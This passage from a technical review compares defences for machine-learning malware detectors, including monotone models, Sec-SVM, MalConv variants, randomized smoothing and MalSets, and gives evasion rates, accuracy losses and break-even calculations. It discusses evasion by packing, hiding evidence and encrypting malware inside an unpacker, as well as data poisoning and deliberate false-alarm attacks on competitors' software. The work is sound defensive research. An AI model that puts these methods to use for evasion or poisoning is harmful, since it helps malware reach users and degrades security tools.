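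McFadden and colleagues also used their attack for adversarial training. Over 15 rounds, they trained a white-box version of the attack against each detector and added the disguised malware it produced to the training data. After this training, their white-box attack succeeded 9.9% of the time, and an older attack that adds the most effective piece at each step succeeded 16.3% of the time. In the first month of testing, average F1 fell from 80.4 to 74.8, and Sec-SVM's F1 fell from 78.7 to 60.8.

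This protection depended on the defender having the same pieces of code as the attacker. The evasion rate was 8.7% when both had the same half of the collection, but rose to 91.3% when the attacker had the whole collection and the defender had trained on half. A monotone detector doesn't have this weakness, because its proof covers pieces of code that the defender has never seen.

Detectors also need retraining as new malware appears, so McFadden and colleagues propose including fresh attack examples in each monthly update. Over three years, this gave an average F1 of 49.0, compared with 49.8 for monthly updates without attack examples, and an evasion rate of 0.6%. But the attackers in this test were trained once at the start and never updated, and an up-to-date attacker would probably succeed much more often. Against the hardened detectors that had no monthly updates, attackers trained only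 once succeeded 0.1% of the time, while the white-box attack in the main test succeeded 9.9% of the time.

### Malware with no familiar features

None of the eight defences guarantees anything about malware that the detector misses before anyone disguises it. McFadden and colleagues report that 63.8% of the malware from 2022 was misclassified without an attack. The figure was 46.9% when an app needed four antivirus detections instead of two to count as malware. Without retraining, their detectors' average F1 fell from 80.4 in the first month to 26.7 over three years.

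As these detectors aged, the malware they did catch also became easier to disguise. The evasion rate was 70.0% for malware from the same year as the training data, then 78.7%, 89.4% and 95.4% for malware from the next three years. A monotone constraint would prevent those evasions but not the decline in detection.

### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning* means planting files in the training data so that the detector learns something false. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity doesn't prevent it. They say someone could poison MalSets by adding malicious features to benign apps, but they did not test this. If the planted apps are labeled benign, training will tend to give those features less weight, and real malware that has them may then go undetected. The model is still monotone and its proof still valid, but the proof doesn't help with malware that the detector no longer flags.

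In principle, a monotone detector is more exposed to this kind of poisoning than an ordinary one. An attacker could create pairs like the downloader and the installer in the boosted-trees example, where a monotone detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the benign program. Suppose a vendor tolerates 100 false positives among 10,000 benign training files. If 101 of those files are planted apps with all the malware's features, the vendor must either miss the malware or exceed the limit. An ordinary model might distinguish the planted apps by a harmless feature that the malware lacks.

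The attacker still has to get benign labels for the planted apps. In the MalSets study, two antivirus detections are enough to label an app as malware, and a benign app full of malicious features might well trigger them. But MalSets learns from only 400 newly labelled apps a month, so a few planted apps could make up a noticeable share.

The retraining experiments in the MalSets study don't answer this question, because they gave disguised malware its correct label.

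### Which attacks each defence leaves open

In the table, "closed" means that the defence's proof rules out the attack, and "open" means that the defence guarantees nothing against it.

| Defence | Hiding evidence | Additions that lower a feature or hide content | Changes beyond a size limit | Unfamiliar malware, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone boosted trees | Open | Closed if additions can't lower any feature | Closed (no limit) | Open |
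| Non-negative MalConv | Open | Open, because of the reading limit | Closed for appended bytes, once the padding is fixed | Open |
| Sec-SVM | Open beyond a few features | Closed, but additions can still lower the score | Open | Open |
| PDF classifiers with proved properties | Closed for certified files, but only for the deletions covered in training | Closed | Closed for certified files, if training covered insertions anywhere | Open |
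| Features that can only rise | Open, except for disguises the designer allowed for | Closed | Closed (no limit) | Open |
| Voting over random deletions | Closed for small edits | Closed for small edits | Open | Open |
| Voting over fixed pieces | Closed for one overwritten stretch of limited size | Open, because insertions can shift later pieces | Open | Open |
| MalSets | Open | Closed if the extractor still returns every string | Closed (no limit) | Open |

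### Causing false alarms on purpose

If additions can only raise the score, someone can add suspicious content to a harmless program to get it flagged. This attack can also work on an ordinary detector, but the program's developer may be able to offset the suspicious content by adding harmless content. A company might use the attack to make antivirus products block a competitor's software, and a criminal might use it to cause so many false alarms that the vendor raises its threshold or customers start ignoring warnings.

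The attacker has to get the content into the copy that people use, because altering a private copy doesn't change the copies on other computers. They might do this through a shared code library or a document that includes other people's text. The attack could also work through training data, if the vendor labels an altered copy as malicious and the detector then learns to associate the rest of the program with malware.

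McFadden and colleagues, Scano and colleagues, and Herzog and colleagues all define a successful attack as one that makes malware pass as benign. None of them tested the reverse, in which an attacker gets a benign program flagged as malware, or reported a real case of it. Most research on these defences uses the same definition, probably because criminals profit directly from evasion. Someone who can alter a trusted program can usually do more harm by putting malware in it than by getting it flagged.

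RS-Del comes closest to measuring the risk, because its certificates also cover benign files. Lowering the share of votes needed to flag a file strengthens the certificates for malware but weakens those for benign files. With a 5% threshold, the median certified radius for benign files was only 10 bytes. Sec-SVM also offers some protection, because its upper bound on weights limits how much each added feature can raise the score. Monotonicity alone sets no such limit, and with max pooling a single very suspicious string might be enough to get a benign file flagged.

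### Whether it helps to make attackers hide evidence

These defences could be worthwhile even if they only force attackers to hide evidence instead of adding content. Hiding evidence is riskier because it means changing code the malware needs. Scano and colleagues examined 50 apps that an earlier tool, ADE, had modified by both adding and hiding content. Only 8 still behaved as before, and 30 crashed.

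DroidBreaker weakens this argument. Of its 50 modified apps, 46 passed the behaviour test, compared with 32 for the repaired transplantation software and 28 for AdvDroidZero, both of which only add content. The quality of the tool seems to have mattered more than whether it hid anything. A good tool takes a lot of work to develop, but other attackers can reuse it with little effort. Scano and colleagues released DroidBreaker so that researchers can test defences, under a licence that forbids harmful use.

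Packing and obfuscation were also routine long before DroidBreaker, using ready-made programs such as DexGuard and Lime Crypter. The monotone trees of Incer and colleagues relied heavily on the presence of a packer. A criminal who already packs malware to evade signatures has no extra work to do when a vendor adds a monotone detector. Scano and colleagues excluded packed apps to avoid unrelated crashes, so DroidBreaker's results provide little evidence about this case.

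Defenders can reply that unpacking a program or watching it run exposes what its author has hidden. DroidBreaker's behaviour test supports this, because function calls that the tool had hidden from static detectors still appeared in the phone's logs. Scano and colleagues used those logs to confirm that the apps still worked. A detector that read them would still have had that evidence after the attack. A monotone model like the one Chistyakov and colleagues built for execution logs would also prevent the attacker from burying the evidence under harmless activity.

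Running programs takes longer than scanning them. Scano and colleagues ran each app for four minutes, using a real phone partly because much modern malware detects emulators. They argue that static analysis can't reliably identify the unreachable code or indirect function calls used to disguise malware, and that no machine-learning malware detector yet removes them before classification.

A monotone detector forces attackers to hide evidence, which helps most when the detector examines unpacked programs or execution logs, where evidence is hard to hide. It helps much less on packed files, because the attacker has already hidden most of the evidence.

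## What the defences cost in accuracy

When nobody is attacking, each of the eight defences misses more malware or raises more false alarms than an ordinary detector. The table below shows the ordinary detector's figure before each arrow and the defended one's after it. The figures for Sec-SVM and MalSets come from the Android benchmark of Herzog and colleagues, and the rest come from the researchers who proposed each defence.

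| Defence | Measure | Test data | Without attack | Under attack | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone boosted trees | Detection at about 1% false positives | VirusTotal programs, later than training | 74.6% → 61.9% | No attack run | Any additions that lower no feature |
| Non-negative MalConv | Detection | 80,000 Windows programs | 97.2% → 88.8% | Evasion 95.4% → 0.6% | Any appended bytes, once the padding is fixed |
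| Sec-SVM | F1 | Hypercube apps, later than training | 30.5 → 26.9 | Evasion 100% → 100% | A few additions |
| PDF network trained on properties A, B and E | Accuracy | Contagio PDFs | 99.95% → 99.15% | Proved to stay flagged after any insertion: 0% → 89% | Any insertions, for certified files |
| Monotone trees on 40 features that can only rise | AUC | Windows programs, new malware families | 97.5% → 76.2% | Evasion 25% → 0% | Any change the designers listed |
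| RS-Del, 99.5% deletion | Accuracy | Sleipnir2 programs, random split | 98.9% → 96.5% | Evasion by GAMMA 99.2% → 99.6% (at 97% deletion) | A median of 137 edited bytes |
| CS-MalConv | Accuracy | BODMAS programs, later than training | 97.0% → 96.1% | Detection 33.0% → 85.2% | Changes of limited size |
| MalSets | F1 | Hypercube apps, later than training | 48.1 → 38.4 | Evasion 96.5% → 0% | Any added strings |

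### Why the rows can't be ranked

The size of the loss depends heavily on the measure. Fleshman and colleagues reported that non-negative weights lowered MalConv's detection rate by 8.4 points, its accuracy by 4.7, its AUC by 2.8 and its precision by 0.5. The PDF network has the smallest loss in the table, 0.8 points of accuracy, but its false positive rate rose from 0.07% to 1.89%.

Similar AUCs can hide even larger differences in how much malware detectors catch at a low false positive rate. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, tested two unconstrained detectors on a collection of 20 million Windows files from the security company Sophos. An average of five boosted-tree models had an AUC of 98.4%, and an average of five neural networks had an AUC of 99.8%. With thresholds set for a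 false positive rate of 0.001%, the trees caught 10% of the malware and the networks 80%.

F1 also depends on how common malware is in the test set. *TESSERACT* (2018) argues that unrealistic shares of malware, together with training files newer than the test files, had inflated published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android detectors.

In a realistic test, the training labels must predate the test files, just as the training files do. Antivirus products often recognise a file only weeks after it appears, so a label collected later contains knowledge that a real detector would not have had. *Back to the Future* reports that applying this rule to labels as well as files lowered detection from 91% to 72%, at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Incer and colleagues followed the rule for labels too, so their detection rates are lower than they would have been under the easier test.

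The measured loss also depends on which ordinary detector is used for comparison. In the benchmark of Herzog and colleagues, a monotone detector that took the largest value over the fixed list of 10,000 features had an F1 of 36.9. This was 0.6 points below DeepDrebin, the network the design started from, and 8.8 points below the same detector without the monotone layer. The 8.8-point gap isolates the effect of the constraint, while the 0.6-point gap also includes the gains from a better design and better training.

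### What a false positive rate means in use

Suppose a company scans 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. A detector like the monotone trees, with a 62% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, catches 62 malicious files and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 benign ones. About three in five of its alarms are false, even though its false positive rate is only 1%. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, calls this the base-rate fallacy.

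False alarms can be a bigger problem on real networks, where benign files outnumber malicious ones by 80 to 1, according to an estimate cited by Nguyen and colleagues. If half of its test set was malware, the non-negative MalConv wrongly flagged about 9% of benign files. On a network with that 80 to 1 ratio, it would raise about eight false alarms for every malicious file it caught.

False alarms take up analysts' time and can block software that people need. According to Nguyen and colleagues, vendors generally want a false positive rate of 0.1% at most, and preferably 0.001% or less. Their results for the two unconstrained detectors show how much detection can depend on this limit:

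| Target false positive rate | Boosted trees: detection | Neural networks: detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.6% | 97.8% |
| 0.1% | 52.6% | 94.4% |
| 0.01% | 23.0% | 90.2% |
| 0.001% | 9.9% | 80.2% |

(The trees overshot the first two targets, with actual rates of 1.2% and 0.15%.)

The comparison of the eight defences doesn't report how much malware any defended detector catches at a false positive rate of 0.1% or below, and most of its test sets are too small to measure this. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a result is unlikely to be accurate if the number of test files multiplied by the target false positive rate is less than 100. A target of 0.1% therefore needs at least 100,000 files, and 0.001% needs at least 10 million. Even their test set of 4.2 million files is too small for a target of 0.001%.

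A monotone constraint could reduce accuracy more at these rates. In the boosted-trees example, a monotone model couldn't catch the malicious downloaders without also flagging the installers that resembled them. If there were 50 such installers among 10,000 benign files, a vendor that tolerates 100 false alarms could accept flagging all 50, but one that tolerates only 10 would have to miss every downloader.

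But the ordinary model also detects less malware at a stricter threshold, so the gap between it and the defended model could shrink. A detector that catches only 10% of malware can't lose more than 10 percentage points. The published losses at a 1% false-positive rate are therefore a poor guide to the loss at 0.1%, which could be larger or smaller.

### When a defence pays for itself

A defence that misses more malware every day can still catch more overall if enough attackers use the trick it blocks. If a share *a* of malware uses the attack, a detector with detection rate *d* and evasion rate *e* catches a share *d*(1 − *ae*). The two versions of MalConv catch the same amount when

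0.972 × (1 − 0.954*a*) = 0.888 × (1 − 0.006*a*)

which gives *a* = 0.084 / 0.922, or about 9%. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the ordinary model starts with a lead of 84 catches and loses about nine of them for every ten files that attackers disguise.

This calculation assumes that the two models raise similar numbers of false alarms. They do at these thresholds, but the last example showed that neither threshold would be usable on a real network. At a stricter threshold, the detection rates and the break-even point would change.

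The calculation also assumes that attackers know the model's weights. If a less informed attacker succeeded against the ordinary model only half the time, the break-even point would rise to about 17%. On the other hand, it counts every malicious file equally, and criminals who disguise their malware may do more damage with it.

The assumption most likely to fail is that attackers don't change their methods. If half of those who used to add content respond to the new detector by successfully hiding evidence, the break-even point again rises to about 17%. If nine in ten do so, it rises to about two thirds, and if all do, the non-negative model never breaks even.

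If added content never evades the monotone model and always evades the ordinary one, the break-even point is the share of the ordinary model's catches that the monotone model loses. For the monotone trees of Incer and colleagues, this share averages 17%, but ranges from about 10% at the second cut-off date to 26% at the last. To choose between the two models, a vendor would need to know the frequency of additive attacks to within a few percentage points and how its own detectors will perform on next year's malware.

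### Flagging a file if either model does

Running a monotone model beside an ordinary one can avoid this choice. At a similar false positive rate, the pairs that Incer and colleagues tested detected slightly more malware than the ordinary model alone even without an attack, so they do better than it whether or not attackers disguise their malware. The monotone model alone would catch more than the pair only if attackers disguised more than about 69% of malware.

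Pairing a monotone model with a second model narrows the guarantee. The pair's false positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two models' rates, so the monotone model usually needs a stricter threshold than it would alone. The guarantee covers only the malware that the monotone model still catches at that threshold.

A combined detector of this kind won the defenders' half of a 2020 Microsoft competition. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the detector, which flags a Windows program if any of its parts does. One part is a set of monotone boosted trees that count short byte patterns with gaps. Other parts include four ordinary boosted-tree models, hand-written signatures, checks for suspicious unused space, and a record of files already flagged, which helps catch slightly altered versions of them.

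To enter the competition, a defence had to detect at least 90% of malware with at most 1% false positives, on files the teams had never seen. Quiring and colleagues considered recording every submitted file, malicious or not, but decided that this might cause too many false alarms to stay within the 1% limit.

Five attackers then tried to disguise 50 malicious programs, learning only the verdict on each submission. They produced working files that beat at least one of the three defences. Of these files, 23% evaded the winning system, 58% the runner-up and 94% a baseline built on EMBER features. One attacker, who added content from benign programs guided by a genetic algorithm, never evaded the winning system. Another got all 50 programs past it by encrypting each one inside a small program that unpacked it.

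This shows that a monotone model can be part of a system with at most 1% false positives. How much the monotone model contributed is unclear, because several other parts also check for added content, and Quiring and colleagues don't report the monotone model's detection or false positive rate separately.

The guarantee depends on flagging a file when either model flags it. If a vendor averages the two scores instead, and added content cuts the ordinary model's score from 0.9 to 0 while the monotone model's score stays at 0.8, the average falls to 0.4. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020) found that combining classifiers improves robustness when the individual classifiers are robust enough, but that its own combination could not stop mimicry attacks.

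Averaging several monotone models gives another monotone model, because the average score can't fall unless at least one model's score does. Averaging might also recover some detection at the very low false positive rates vendors need. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged five neural networks that differed only in their random starting points, detection at a false positive rate of 0.001% rose from an expected 69% to 80%. They tested only unconstrained models, so the gain for monotone ones is unknown.

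### Switching models when an attack is suspected

Fleshman and colleagues suggested using the non-negative model only during an attack. This doesn't add the two models' false alarms together, because only one model's output is used at a time. But any malware that arrives before the switch is checked only by the unprotected model.

They observed that the non-negative model's confidence was much lower during attacks and proposed using it as a signal. This is hard to reconcile with the guarantee, because if added content can't lower the malware score, it can't make the model less confident about malware it already flags. The padding flaw in MalConv could lower the score slightly, but a vendor would want to fix that flaw, and fixing it would remove the signal.

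Disagreement between the models looks like a more promising signal. If the ordinary model clears a file that the non-negative one flags, someone may have added harmless content to it. But a vendor that switches models for each such file is using the "either" rule and gets all its false alarms. Switching for every file only when disagreements become unusually common would limit false alarms at other times, but a criminal who sends a few disguised files to one company would probably not raise the rate enough for the vendor to notice.

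### Constraining only some features

A detector can also keep using evidence of harmlessness that attackers can't fake. In the linear example at the start, a remote-support tool and some of the malware both scored 3.5 once the model had no negative weights. Suppose the tool carries a signature from a trusted company, and that signature has a weight of −1.0. The tool now scores 2.5, so the threshold can stay at 3.0 and the detector catches the malware with no extra false alarm.

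The guarantee now depends on the signature, because an attacker who steals the company's signing key can also lower the malware's score to 2.5. More generally, the proof covers only additions that leave every unconstrained feature unchanged, and transplanted code may change one as a side effect.

Apart from Yin's report of minimal loss, there is little direct evidence of how much accuracy is saved by constraining only some features. The closest comparison comes from the boosted trees in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that dropped every feature lowered by a recorded attack. Leaving the remaining features unconstrained gave an AUC 7 points higher than constraining them, but it lost the proof of robustness to attacks that raise those features. A partly constrained model would fall somewhere between the two, and its designer would have to decide for each feature whether an attacker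 could easily add it.
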